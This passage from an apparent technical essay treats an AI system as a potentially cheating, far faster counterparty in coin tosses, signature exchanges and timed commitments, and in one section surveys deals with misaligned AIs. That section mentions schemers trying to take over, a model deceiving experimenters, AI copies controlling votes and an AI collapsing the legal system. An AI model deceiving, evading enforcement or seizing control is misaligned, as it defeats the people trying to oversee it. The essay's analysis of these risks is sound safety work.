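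Maji and Wang's *Black-box use of One-way Functions is Useless for Optimal Fair Coin-Tossing* answers much of the question of whether the smaller bias requires the stronger assumption. It covers protocols that use a one-way function as a black box, giving it inputs and reading its outputs without relying on how it works inside. In any such protocol with *r* messages, one party can bias the result by an amount of order 1/√*r* by making a feasible number of extra calls to the function and quitting at the right time. The majority protocol is therefore about as good as a protocol of this kind can be. The same limit applies to black-box use of collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

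A protocol that used the inner workings of a one-way function might still do better, though Maji and Wang note that such constructions are rare. Haitner and colleagues proved that even with these constructions, a bias clearly below 1/√*r* in a protocol with a fixed number of rounds would imply a form of key agreement, which lets two strangers settle on a shared secret over a public line.

A weaker party may therefore have to choose between a larger bias and a riskier assumption. Oblivious transfer and key agreement usually rely on problems with more mathematical structure than a hash function, which gives an opponent with better algorithms more to exploit. If the department worries more about an algorithm it doesn't know about than about a bias of 0.01, the majority protocol is probably the better choice.

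One advantage of the newer protocol is that a powerful opponent can attack only the setup. Once the parties have their shares, the protocol's security does not depend on anyone's computing power. A trusted dealer could secure the setup, but if both sides trusted a dealer, the dealer could toss the coin and they would not need the protocol.

### Counting a quitter as the loser

If both sides openly want different results, Blum's rule that the quitter loses is simpler than any of this. With more than two parties, it is less obvious who should win or lose.

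Chung and colleagues study this with a betting game. Each player stakes one unit of a cryptocurrency on 0 or 1, and the players then toss a coin together. Those who bet correctly gain one unit, and the others lose their stake. Chung and colleagues propose three standards of fairness, which all reduce to Blum's when there are two players:

- **Maximin fairness:** an honest player does no worse than in an honest game, even if everyone else conspires against it.
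- **Cooperative-strategy-proof fairness:** no group can raise its total expected winnings by cheating.
- **Strong Nash fairness:** no group can cheat in a way that benefits every one of its members.

What is possible depends on how the players have bet. The table applies when there are at least three players, they do not all want the same result, and any cheaters have limited computing power.

| Standard | All but one player agree | At least two players on each side |
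|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Only if cheaters can do nothing but quit | Impossible |
| Cooperative-strategy-proof | Possible | Impossible |
| Strong Nash | Possible | Possible |

The impossibility results for evenly matched camps hold even if quitting is the only way to cheat. In the protocol for strong Nash fairness, two players, one from each side, toss a coin using Blum's protocol, and everyone else accepts the result.

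Suppose a hospital will share the month if the department wins. The department and the hospital bet on 1, and the AI system bets on 0. In Chung and colleagues' protocol for the second standard, each party commits to a random bit. The AI system opens its commitment first, then the other two open theirs, and the result is the exclusive-or of the three bits. If the department or the hospital fails to open its commitment, the AI system wins.

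A hospital that secretly sides with the AI system can give the AI system the month by refusing to open. This leaves the department worse off, so the protocol is not maximin fair. But the hospital loses what the AI system gains, so the pair gain nothing in total, and the protocol meets the second standard. This depends on the stakes being equal. If the month is worth ten times as much to the AI system as a share of it is to the hospital, the AI system could pay the hospital to quit, and both would gain.

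Chung and colleagues also point out that one person can join a cryptocurrency game under many names and control most of the players. An AI system that can run many copies of itself could do the same. If cheaters have unlimited computing power and can send any message they like, no protocol can meet any of the three standards.

### Making the quitter pay

Another response is to let a party quit but charge it for doing so. In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, Bentov and Kumaresan define a protocol as fair if a party that quits after receiving its output has to pay the others a penalty agreed beforehand. Bitcoin can collect the penalty automatically because its payments can carry conditions. In early Bitcoin lotteries, each player commits to a secret string and locks up a deposit, which the player gets back by publishing the secret before a deadline. Otherwise, the other player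 can claim the deposit after the deadline.

Suppose the department and the AI system each bet $10,000. In the two-player version of these lotteries, each side also locks up a deposit of twice its bet, or $20,000. Both bets go into a pot that the winner can open only with both secrets. The department publishes its secret, and the AI system sees that it has lost.

- If the AI system publishes its own secret, the department takes the pot and gains $10,000. The AI system loses $10,000 and gets its deposit back.
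- If the AI system stays silent, nobody can open the pot, and the department loses its $10,000 bet. But it collects the $20,000 deposit, so it still gains $10,000. The AI system loses $30,000.

The department ends up with the same amount either way, but it has to wait. The lottery has four stages, and a Bitcoin payment takes about an hour to become almost certainly irreversible, so a cautious game could last four hours. The deadline for the deposits would be an hour after that.

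In these early lotteries, each of *N* players had to deposit *N*(*N* − 1) times the bet. If ten players bet $10,000 each, every player would have to lock up $900,000. *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2016) describes a lottery whose deposit does not grow with the number of players, and *Zero-Collateral Lotteries in Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2017) describes lotteries that need no deposit.

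These results do not contradict Cleve's theorem, because the party left behind may still get no random bit and receives money instead. That is enough for a lottery, where only money is at stake, but the deposits do not include the month on the supercomputer. Suppose the month is worth $1 million to the AI system and the department tosses its own coin whenever the AI system quits. Quitting after a loss gives the AI system a second chance worth $500,000, so the deposit would have to exceed that amount, and $20,000 would not stop it. To set the deposit, the department would need to know how much the AI system values the month. If the rules require equal deposits, the department also has to deposit the same amount.

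Penalties can help even when computing power is unlimited, if the parties can exchange quantum messages. In *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, Arora, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied games in which a win is worth one point and a party caught cheating loses some number of points. Without a penalty, the number of messages grows too fast for any protocol to be efficient as the bias (how far a cheater can raise its expected score above 0.5) shrinks. With a penalty of just 0.01 points, they found a protocol with a bias of at most 10<sup>−8</sup>. It uses only 24 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, but takes 10<sup>16</sup> messages, which would take more than 300 years at a million messages a second. A version with a penalty of one point takes 25,180 messages and allows a bias of 0.09, and Arora and colleagues think it might be possible to run in a laboratory.

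### Whether a much stronger party would pay

All these penalties work only if the cheater has property it would rather keep and someone can take that property away. Bitcoin's deposits depend on the network that records the payments. An attacker needs roughly as much computing power as all the other participants together to undo a payment that several later blocks of payments have confirmed. Few parties have that much, but a protocol for unequal parties should not assume that the stronger party lacks it. The department has to compare both its own computing power and the whole network's with the AI system's.

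Even a small chance of escaping the penalty raises the deposit needed to deter an AI system from quitting. If the system thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping its deposit after quitting, the deposit has to be ten times larger. In the supercomputer example, that means more than $5 million.

In the department's case, the laboratory has property to lose. It can sign a contract and post a deposit, and it has a reason to keep its AI system in line, as long as it can. An AI system acting for itself, however, is not a legal person. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that such a system should doubt that people will let it keep even the money in its own account. That doubt would also weaken a fine, because a party that expects to lose its money anyway has little reason to protect it.

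It is also unclear how much money influences current models. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections on to Fish. The experiment tested only one model, and used a reward rather than a fine, but it suggests the department should not assume a deposit would influence an AI system as it would a company.

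Some writers are hopeful that capable AI systems will accept enforcement because they will need it themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical startup run by AI agents, which license patents, buy data and sign investment deals, and may want to sue if a supplier fails to deliver. An agent that relies on courts in this way has something to lose by defying them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the related argument that, when people want to switch an AI system off temporarily, it may be easier to file the legal paperwork against a cooperative system that has rights than to overpower one that has no rights and resists.

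*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) asks why an AI system would comply with such arrangements if it gets nothing in return. It discusses an answer from the law professor Gabriel Weil, in which trusted people hold contract rights for the AI system's benefit. According to *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, an AI system might find this believable because courts already enforce contracts between people, so it only has to trust the people who hold the rights. This arrangement is no use if the legal system collapses, which a powerful enough AI system might be able to cause.

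Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is fairly optimistic about deals with AI systems that have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. People could put a payment in escrow and release it years later, once they have better tools for checking whether the system kept its word. The system would have a reason to behave in the meantime, because it gets paid only if people stay in charge. But Redwood Research thinks powerful systems with ambitious goals "will just ignore the offer and try to take over". To win them over, people might have to offer a substantial share of control over the future.

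Deals may also be useful only for a short time. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a company that can fully control one version of its model and so doesn't need to bargain with it. After a sudden jump in ability, even $100 billion might not be enough to buy the next version's cooperation. Deals are still promising, according to the post, when people can immediately check that the AI system has done its part. A coin toss looks like such a deal because both sides see the result at once, but the loser gives up the prize later.

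Other AI systems could also do the enforcing. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract between humans and AI systems, which would protect the AI systems from each other as well as from people. Equally capable AI enforcers could match the speed of any system that broke the contract. This seems more promising than expecting people to enforce it alone, but the department would have to trust enforcers that are also far stronger than it is. The proposal also makes an AI system's ownership of its weights and essential computing resources inalienable, so these could not serve as a deposit and a fine would have to come out of something else.

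The remaining approach is to control the prize from the start, so that nobody has to punish a cheater afterwards. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a checkpoint called an Airlock, run by a third party that both sides trust. The Airlock executes an agent's action only if the agent proves that the contract allows it. It can also hold a payment until the agent proves that the work is finished. The guarantee covers malicious agents, since the proof concerns the action, not the agent's intentions. So far the construction handles one agent under one contract.

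The supercomputer centre can play a similar part for the department, since it already controls the month. It has to make sure the AI system cannot get into the machine without permission, but it does not need to know what the AI system wants or seize anything from it.

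## Exchanging signatures when one party computes faster

Suppose the health department and the AI system decide to bargain instead of tossing a coin. The department will use the supercomputer by day, the laboratory will use it by night, and the laboratory will pay the department $50,000. Once they agree on the wording, each side has to send the other its signature.

If the department signs first, the AI system can enforce the contract but isn't yet bound by it. It can spend a week looking for a cheaper machine and sign only if it doesn't find one. The department would have the same advantage if the AI system signed first. Damgård points out in *Practical and Provably Secure Release of a Secret and Exchange of Signatures* that neither party will want to go first, because it may get nothing in return.

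*A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) cites an earlier proof that an exchange of signatures cannot be fair if a single message enables a receiver who knew nothing about a signature to compute all of it. In protocols without a third party, the signers therefore reveal their signatures in small steps.

### Releasing a signature bit by bit

In the simplest version of gradual release, each side signs the contract privately, and the two then take turns revealing their signatures one bit at a time, so neither is ever more than one bit ahead. If the AI system stops and can work out the rest of the department's signature in an hour, a department that computes equally fast can work out the rest of the AI system's in at most two hours, by trying both values of the extra bit it is missing.

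But the AI system could send random bits, and the department would find out only at the end. Even and colleagues prevent this with pairs of secret keys:

1. Each side makes *n* pairs of keys and encrypts a standard message with each key, so that the other side can recognise the right keys when it has them.
2. Each side signs a declaration that the contract binds it if the other side can present both keys from any one pair.
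3. By oblivious transfer, each side receives one key from each of the other's pairs. The sender does not learn which one.
4. The parties take turns revealing the next bit of every key.

To keep the department from completing any pair, the AI system would have to send false bits for at least one key in every pair. The department already has one key from each pair, so each false key has a one-in-two chance of exposing the fraud. With 20 pairs, the AI system would go undetected about once in a million attempts. Blum independently published a similar protocol, but it relied on an assumption about numbers that was soon found to be false.

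The party that reveals its bits second has a slight advantage. Norman and Shmatikov, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing*, studied the protocol with PRISM, a program that checks every move a cheater could make and calculates the probability of a bad outcome. They found that the second party always reaches a point where it has a complete pair while the first party is still one bit short. Sending the bits in a different order can give each side a roughly even chance of finishing first.

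Tedrick (1985), in *Fair Exchange of Secrets*, reduced the advantage of stopping early by having the parties reveal less than a bit at a time. For example, a party might announce that the next three bits of a key are not 101, which rules out one of eight possibilities. The other party then does the same. The party that stops has at most a 5-to-4 advantage instead of 2-to-1. Tedrick also noticed that even if both searches take the same time on average, one party may get lucky and finish much sooner, so a party that likes to gamble might quit and hope to finish first. Requiring many keys instead of one makes the two search times more alike.

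### When one side searches faster

All this effort is to remove a two-to-one advantage. The first assumption Even and colleagues list is that both parties have approximately the same computing power, which is not true of the department and the AI system.

The department is therefore in the position of the small investor in Beaver's example. If the AI system quits when each side is still missing 40 bits, each has about 1.1 trillion possibilities to try. The AI system can test a billion a second and needs at most 18 minutes, while the department can test a million a second and needs up to 13 days.

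The AI system can also choose when to quit. Suppose the contract is worthless unless a party can enforce it within a day. In that time the AI system can recover 46 missing bits by search, and the department can recover 36. For ten rounds, from 46 missing bits down to 37, the AI system could finish in time and the department could not. If the parties exchange a bit a second, the department is at risk for ten seconds. Damgård warns that unequal hardware could be a serious problem for contracts that depend on dates.

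Garay, MacKenzie and colleagues (2006), in *Resource Fairness and Composability of Cryptographic Protocols*, precisely defined the kind of fairness that gradual release can provide. A protocol is resource-fair if, whenever one party learns the result, every other party can learn it too by spending "roughly the same amount of resources". The only resource they consider is computation time, measured in steps.

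The definition of resource fairness uses an imagined trusted service that normally gives everyone the result at once. A cheater may get the result early by using some amount of computation. The service must then let each honest party get the same result with at most that amount. A real protocol is resource-fair if no observer could tell it apart from this service and the cheater in the imagined version does not need much more computation than the real cheater.

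An earlier version of the definition required the protocol to allow for the cheater's computing power. The published version requires only that an honest party have the option of investing resources. Whether the party has enough resources to do so is outside the protocol.

If the AI system quits and finishes the computation alone in 1.1 trillion steps, resource fairness guarantees that the department can finish in about 1.1 trillion steps too. The protocol meets this standard even if those steps take the AI system 18 minutes and the department 13 days. The department might not have the computing power to finish, and Garay and colleagues acknowledge that an exchange can still be unfair in the ordinary sense if a party cannot get the resources it asks for.

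Their own protocol, like an earlier signature exchange by Dan Boneh and Moni Naor, leaves the parties with a computation that seems hard to divide among many machines. This helps the department if the AI system has more machines, but not if it has faster ones.

### Revealing an answer without leaving a puzzle

Beaver addressed the case of the investment firm by leaving nothing to compute. His method is for parties who jointly work out a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a buyer's secret limit is above a seller's secret price. The protocol produces a long series of coin flips slightly biased towards the right answer, instead of revealing the bits of a key.

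For example, the protocol could use a million flips, each showing the right answer 51% of the time. The first few give almost no information, but the majority of all million is almost certain to be right. Each flip changes a party's odds of guessing correctly by a factor of at most about 1.04, so a party that quits after seeing one more flip than the other knows only slightly more. A faster computer doesn't help it learn more from the flips it has seen. To do that, it would have to break the encryption that protects the joint computation.

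A signature doesn't work this way, because a court will not enforce a contract based on a good guess. But the parties can write the uncertainty into the contract.

### A contract that is valid with some probability

Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues (1990), in *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*, describe a protocol that is fair "even if A and B have vastly different computing powers". It needs a judge both parties trust, but the judge acts only if something goes wrong. The 1985 conference version states that even this approximate kind of fairness requires a trusted third party.

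Every message in the protocol is a signed statement that the contract shall be valid with probability *p*. If the department goes first, the protocol works as follows:

1. The department chooses a small probability *v* and sends a statement with *p* = *v*. This is the risk it will accept of the AI system being able to enforce the contract when the department cannot.
2. The AI system replies with a *p* that is higher by a factor β.
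3. The department raises *p* again, by a factor α. The parties continue like this until both have sent a statement with *p* = 1, which is an ordinary signature.
4. If one party stops early, the other sends the judge the best statement it has received.
5. The judge waits until a cutoff date written into the contract and then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If *p* is at least as large as that number, the contract is valid and binds both parties. Otherwise neither is bound.

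If both parties submit statements, the judge uses the same random number for both. Ben-Or and colleagues call a party "privileged" if it can get the judge to declare the contract valid. Nobody knows which parties are privileged before the judge draws the number, so fairness is defined in terms of probabilities.

The protocol is (*v*, ε)-fair to the department if, as long as the department follows the rules, there is at most an ε chance that the department is not privileged given that the AI system is, at every step where the AI system's chance of being privileged is greater than *v*.

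For example, suppose *v* = 0.1, α = 1.1 and β = 1.05, the values used in PRISM's *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, a case study on the program's website. The exchange takes 17 rounds, and the table below shows some of them. The last column gives the chance that, if the AI system quit instead of replying, only it could enforce the contract.

| Round | Department sends | AI system replies | Risk to the department |
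|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.206 | 0.216 | 0.019 |
| 11 | 0.422 | 0.444 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 0.868 | 0.912 | 0.079 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.088 |

Suppose the AI system quits after the department's sixth message. It holds a statement with *p* = 0.206, and the department holds one with *p* = 0.187 from the round before. Either party can enforce the contract if the judge draws 0.15, and neither can if the judge draws 0.5. The AI system has an advantage only if the number falls between 0.187 and 0.206, which happens about 2% of the time.

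After the first round, the chance that the department is not privileged, given that the AI system is, never exceeds 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. The protocol is therefore (0.1, 0.091)-fair to the department. Reducing the risk takes more messages. With *v* = 0.01, α = 1.01 and β = 1.005, each side has to send 310 messages. With *v* = 0.001, α = 1.001 and β = 1.0005, each has to send 4,609. Two computers could exchange that many quickly, but not if a clerk had to approve each one.

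Computing speed does not help a party that quits, because the statements are in plain language and the judge's number does not exist yet, so there is no puzzle to finish. The AI system could gain an advantage only by forging a signature or predicting the number. The proof of fairness assumes only that there are functions that are hard to invert in a weak sense. Longer keys can therefore offset a thousandfold advantage in speed, as they can in a commitment, but an unknown algorithm for forging signatures would still defeat the protocol.

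The parties have to trust the judge to draw the number fairly, use the same number for both and keep it secret until the cutoff date. If the AI system learned the number earlier, it could quit at the moment that benefited it most. The judge can avoid keeping records by calculating the number from the text of the contract and a secret key, but then the AI system must not be able to find that key. The judge must also still be available after the cutoff date and have enough authority to enforce the ruling.

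### A judge who answers too soon

The main practical drawback is the wait. If the AI system goes silent on the first day of a month-long negotiation, the department will not know until the end of the month whether it has a contract. An earlier cutoff date would shorten the wait, but if it is too early, many honest exchanges would go to the judge because of slow messages.

An obvious improvement is for the judge to draw the number and rule as soon as either party asks. Norman and Shmatikov used PRISM to analyze each arrangement, assuming that a cheater could quit, call the judge for no reason and delay the judge's messages, but could not forge messages or block them forever. The table gives the cheater's highest probability of reaching a point where it can enforce the contract and the other party cannot. Here the cheater is the AI system and the other party is the department.

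| *v* | α | β | Judge waits | Judge answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.100 | 0.708 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 0.100 | 0.918 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 0.010 | 0.907 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.0001 | 0.001 | 0.901 |

PRISM can only handle a finite number of cases, so in these runs the judge's number had 1,000 possible values. Norman and Shmatikov also calculated the probabilities for a continuous range and found that a cheater could bring its chance of success as close to 1 as it liked.

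In the attack, the AI system calls the judge right after the department's first message and claims that the department has stopped responding. The judge draws a number and probably rules the contract invalid. The AI system delays the judge's notice to the department and continues the exchange. Each time the department sends a higher *p*, the AI system submits it to the judge, until the judge rules the contract valid.

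This works because the judge remembers the number but not the earlier rulings. When the judge waits, the AI system must choose when to quit before anyone knows the number, so it can take only one of the risks in the last column of the 17-round example, each at most 0.1. If the judge answers at once, the AI system can try every round in turn, and the risks from all 17 rounds add up to about 0.71, which agrees with PRISM's result. The AI system also chooses β, and if it raises its own promises in smaller steps, the department's promises alone cover more of the range.

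The attack takes almost no computing power but requires control over the network. Norman and Shmatikov found that the longer a cheater can delay the judge's notice, the more likely it is to succeed. The attack could be prevented if the judge's messages always reached the department faster than the AI system's. That may be hard to arrange, since people can usually contact the authorities more easily than the authorities can find them.

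The judge could also remember the first ruling and repeat it, but would then have to keep a record of every disputed contract forever. Another option is to punish anyone who asks twice, but an honest party might ask again because the judge's first reply got lost or the other side's message arrived late. Keeping the records seems like the easiest of these fixes for the department, since storage is cheap and the judge would hear only disputes.

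### Third parties with more or less to do

In another protocol, by Michael Rabin, which Norman and Shmatikov also analysed, a third party publishes a random whole number from 1 to *N* every day. The parties choose a future date and take turns promising to be bound if that day's number is 1, then 2, and so on. If one of them quits, the chance that only one is bound is at most 1/*N*. With *N* = 100, even with a faster computer, the AI system has at most a one-in-a-hundred chance of binding the department alone. But the third party has to act even when both sides are honest.

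The "cancellation center" that Even and colleagues mention lets the department send its signature first. If the AI system does not reply within a reasonable time, the department cancels, and the contract never takes effect. The scheme is simple and needs no random numbers, but the cancellation has to arrive before the deadline. An AI system that could block the department's messages until then would have a binding contract without having signed it.

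In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner aim for exact fairness with an optimistic protocol, which calls on the third party only when something goes wrong. Each side first encrypts its signature so that only the third party can read it, and proves to the other side that the encrypted copy contains the right signature. The two sides then exchange their unencrypted signatures. If the AI system takes the department's signature and sends nothing back, the department gives the encrypted copy to the third party, which decrypts it.

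Either party can stop waiting at any time and get a final answer from the third party. Earlier optimistic protocols relied on time limits, which left one party waiting too long if they were generous and exposed the other to cheating if they were strict. Asokan and colleagues avoid this by having the third party keep a record of its decisions. A typical exchange takes only a few rounds and a few kilobytes of data. The department also gets the AI system's real signature instead of a certificate that the AI system owes it one.

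The AI system's speed gives it no advantage here unless it can break the encryption or forge signatures. But the department has to trust that the third party is honest and that it can eventually be reached, even if the AI system can delay messages. A dishonest third party could open the department's encrypted signature for the AI system and give the department nothing. Asokan and colleagues mention a companion protocol for signing contracts in which a third party that cheats will eventually get caught.

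Optimistic exchange is probably the better choice for the department if the supercomputer centre is willing to keep records and answer promptly. If the department can find only a judge who will keep no records and rule on a fixed date, it can use the protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues and accept a small, known risk. It should turn down gradual release unless it can search for missing bits about as fast as the AI system can, or take a deposit large enough to deter quitting.

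## Delays that extra machines cannot shorten

Many machines can share the work of guessing a key, so gradual release favours the side with more machines. Some calculations seem impossible to share, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Cryptographers use these calculations to build delays that last about as long on a thousand machines as on one.

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt messages so that nobody could read them until a set time. For example, a sealed bid would stay secret until the bidding closes. They considered using a key short enough to guess, but rejected this because many machines could share the search and a lucky guess could find the key at any time.

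### Squaring again and again

A time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes to get *n* and picks a starting number *a*. The solver squares *a*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, squares that remainder, and so on for *s* steps. The result is the remainder when *a* raised to the power 2<sup>*s*</sup> is divided by *n*, and the solver uses it to recover the key to the encrypted message.

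If the primes are 11 and 23, *n* is 253. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 253 gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to compute the whole list in order, because squaring 202 is the only obvious way to reach 71.

Someone who knows the primes, 11 and 23, can subtract one from each and multiply the results to get 220. Powers of 2 leave the same remainder modulo 253 whenever their exponents differ by a multiple of 220. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 144 more than a multiple of 220, so the answer is the remainder of 2<sup>144</sup>, again 71. The shortcut saves little work for ten squarings. For a million squarings, it reduces the exponent to 56, and the whole calculation takes about 30 multiplications.

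In this small example a solver would soon notice that the list repeats every 20 steps, but real puzzles use an *n* of about 2,048 bits. If a puzzle requires 2<sup>40</sup> squarings, about 1.1 trillion, and each takes a microsecond, the solver needs about 13 days. Another 999 machines would not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before it. Several processors can share the work within a single squaring, but the gain is small. The puzzle's maker needs about 3,000 multiplications, or three milliseconds.

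Nobody has proved that the squarings must be done in order. Katz, Loss and Xu come closest in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*. They consider algorithms that build every number they output by multiplying or inverting numbers they already have. Any such algorithm that reaches the result in fewer than *s* steps would give a way to factor *n*. But a real algorithm could produce numbers in other ways, such as by adding them. The theorem also covers only finding the result, while some uses require that nobody can even tell the result from a random number.

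Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues noted in *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (2015) that 22 years of interest in time-lock puzzles had produced only one candidate. Cryptographers have since built delays from more general assumptions, but Boneh, Bünz and Fisch write in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* that the tools these require are too inefficient to use in practice.

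A puzzle also fixes only the amount of computation, so the delay depends on when the solver starts and how fast its computer is. If the department leaves a 13-day puzzle untouched for a year, it will still take 13 days to solve. Using more computers doesn't shorten that time, but using a faster one does. Rivest and colleagues thought this tolerable because consumers could buy hardware nearly as fast as anything a large intelligence agency had. The department can't be so sure that its hardware is nearly as fast as the AI system's.

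"Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto" favors trusted agents when exact timing matters. Each agent publishes a new secret every hour. The sender encrypts the message, splits the key into shares, and has each agent lock one share with a secret that the agent will publish at the chosen hour. If any three of five shares are enough to rebuild the key, the message can still be opened when two agents disappear, and two dishonest agents cannot open it early. This may suit a weaker party better than a time-lock puzzle, since the delay does not depend on how fast anyone can square numbers.

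### Commitments that open by force

The department could not rely on a time-lock puzzle alone as a commitment, because the AI system could send a puzzle with nothing inside and the department would not find out until 13 days later. *Weakly Secret Bit Commitment* (Syverson, 1998) proposed using time-lock puzzles as commitments that stay secret only for a limited time. *Timed Commitments* (Boneh and Naor) added a way for the receiver to check in advance that the value can be recovered.

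Their (*T*, *t*, ε) timed commitment has three phases:

1. **Commit.** The sender fixes a value and convinces the receiver that it can recover that value alone within time *T*.
2. **Open.** The sender reveals the value and proves that it is the right one.
3. **Forced opening.** If the sender refuses to open, the receiver computes for at most *T* and recovers the value, along with a proof that others can check without repeating the work.

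The other two numbers, *t* and ε, measure how well the commitment hides the value. A receiver who works for less than *t*, even on a very large number of processors, can tell the value from a random string with an advantage of at most ε. If *T* is 72 minutes, *t* is 30 minutes and ε is one in a billion, an honest receiver needs at most 72 minutes, and a receiver with a warehouse full of machines learns practically nothing in the first 30.

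To build such a commitment, the sender makes its own *n*, so it knows the primes and can compute the end of a long chain of squarings without doing every step. It uses the numbers just before the end to hide the value. In the small example, a chain of eight squarings ends in 31, and the number before that is 36. Since 36 is even, it counts as 0, and the sender combines this 0 with its secret bit by exclusive-or. To open the commitment, the sender reveals 36. The receiver squares it to get 31 and works out the bit. An extra check rules out the other numbers whose squares leave remainder 31 when divided by *n*.

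The sender must also prove that 31 is the end of the chain, without making the receiver compute the whole chain. It sends the results after 1, 2, 4 and 8 squarings, which are 4, 16, 9 and 31, and proves that each follows correctly from the one before. A chain of 2<sup>40</sup> squarings needs only 40 of these proofs, and they reveal nothing about the primes. A cheating sender has about a 1-in-128 chance of passing one run of the test, so ten runs reduce the chance to 2<sup>−70</sup>. Boneh and Naor estimate that the receiver needs at most 1,000 exponentiations. If each takes three milliseconds, the department could finish in about three seconds.

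### A coin toss that survives a quitter

With a timed commitment, the department and the AI system can toss a coin in three messages:

1. The AI system picks a random bit *a* and sends a timed commitment to it.
2. The department picks a random bit *b* and sends it openly before a deadline.
3. The AI system opens its commitment, and the result is the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*.

If the AI system refuses to open its commitment, the department opens it by force. In Blum's protocol, an AI system that disliked the result could quit, and the department would have to toss again. Here both bits are already fixed, so refusing only delays the result, by about 72 minutes with a chain of 2<sup>32</sup> squarings.

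The bias is negligible. Cleve's theorem rules out negligible bias for ordinary protocols of any practical length, but Boneh and Naor avoid that limit by assuming that the parties' clocks roughly agree. They fix a shorter time α and a longer time β, such as one minute and two minutes. The clocks may differ, but if one honest party starts measuring α and another later starts measuring β, the party measuring α must finish first. α must also be long enough for a message and its reply, and β must be shorter than the time the commitment stays hidden.

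The timing matters because Cleve's attacker must know its backup output, the bit it would produce if the other side quit, before sending its next message. After the AI system commits, the department's backup is the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*. A dishonest department would need more than an hour to compute it, but its reply is due within a minute. Once the reply arrives, the AI system knows the result but can no longer change what the department will output.

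When the parties have unequal computing power, it matters which one commits. If the department commits, a sufficiently fast AI system could force the commitment open before the deadline and choose *b* to win. In the example, it would have to do about 72 squarings per microsecond instead of one. If the AI system commits, its speed doesn't help, because it already knows *a*. Extra computing power also doesn't let it change *a*, provided that the department hides its test questions in an unconditionally hiding commitment until the AI system has sent its part of the proof.

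So the AI system should probably be the committer in a timed toss, although the department was the better choice in Blum's toss. The department still needs a machine that can finish the forced opening, and the AI system has to believe that this machine isn't too fast. The network must also be reliable, because an AI system that could delay the department's message might claim that an honest reply was late.

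Forced opening has a similar use in auctions. Suppose the supercomputer centre sells the month to the highest bidder at the second-highest price, and the bidders submit their bids as ordinary commitments. A dishonest auctioneer could plant several fake bids and open only those below the winning bid to push up the price. With timed commitments, the auctioneer has to open every bid, forcing open any that the bidder does not open.

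### Exchanging signatures without a race between machines

Boneh and Naor also used repeated squaring to make gradual release safer against a party with many machines. In their exchange, a signature is a square root, modulo the signer's own *n*, of a number derived from the contract. Finding such a root requires the signer's primes. The exchange works as follows:

1. Each side sends a list of the results after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2<sup>40</sup> squarings, and proves that the list is correct.
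2. Each side multiplies its signature by one square root of every number in its list, and sends the product. The other side can check the product by squaring it, but cannot extract the signature without the roots.
3. The two sides take turns revealing the roots, starting from the end of the list.

The root of each number in the list is the number before it in the chain, so anyone can find it by squaring enough times. The last root takes almost 2<sup>40</sup> squarings, and the one before it takes half as many. Each root a party reveals therefore halves the work left for the other side.

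Suppose the AI system quits when it still needs 2<sup>32</sup> squarings to get the department's signature. At a microsecond each, they take 72 minutes. The department is one root behind, so it needs about twice as many squarings, which take 2.4 hours. Adding a thousand machines would not shorten either time.

The protection does not cover faster machines. Boneh and Naor write that fairness holds "as long as Bob's machines run at approximately the same speed as Alice's". If the AI system squares numbers ten times faster than the department, the department needs about 20 times as long as the AI system to finish, instead of twice as long.

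Spacing the list differently lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.62, but the parties need about 58 steps instead of 40. Any exchange without a third party faces a similar trade-off. Boneh and Naor proved that if forging a signature takes 2<sup>50</sup> times as long as making and checking one, keeping the two sides within a factor of two takes at least 50 rounds.

The exchange also benefits the department because the AI system cannot prove to an outsider that the department is about to sign without first doing the long computation. Until then, the system can't take the half-finished contract to another supercomputer centre and use it to get a better price.

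The start of the exchange is a bigger problem. If the department sends its product first, the AI system could stop responding and compute the department's signature in about 13 days, while the department would have nothing to compute from. Pinkas, in *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation*, points out this gap for parties who exchange the results of a joint calculation using ordinary timed commitments. His solution starts with a commitment that nobody could force open, such as one that needs 2<sup>80</sup> squarings, or about 38 billion years at a microsecond each. The parties then take turns sending hints that each halve the remaining work, and the receiver can check every hint. This takes about 80 rounds.

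All these methods assume that repeated squaring is hard to speed up. Abusalah and Avitabile, in *Black-Box Timed Commitments from Time-Lock Puzzles*, call this assumption a "security bottleneck", since every earlier timed commitment relied on it. They show how to build timed commitments from any time-lock puzzle and standard cryptographic tools, so a new kind of puzzle could replace repeated squaring if someone found a shortcut for it.

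### Delays that anyone can check

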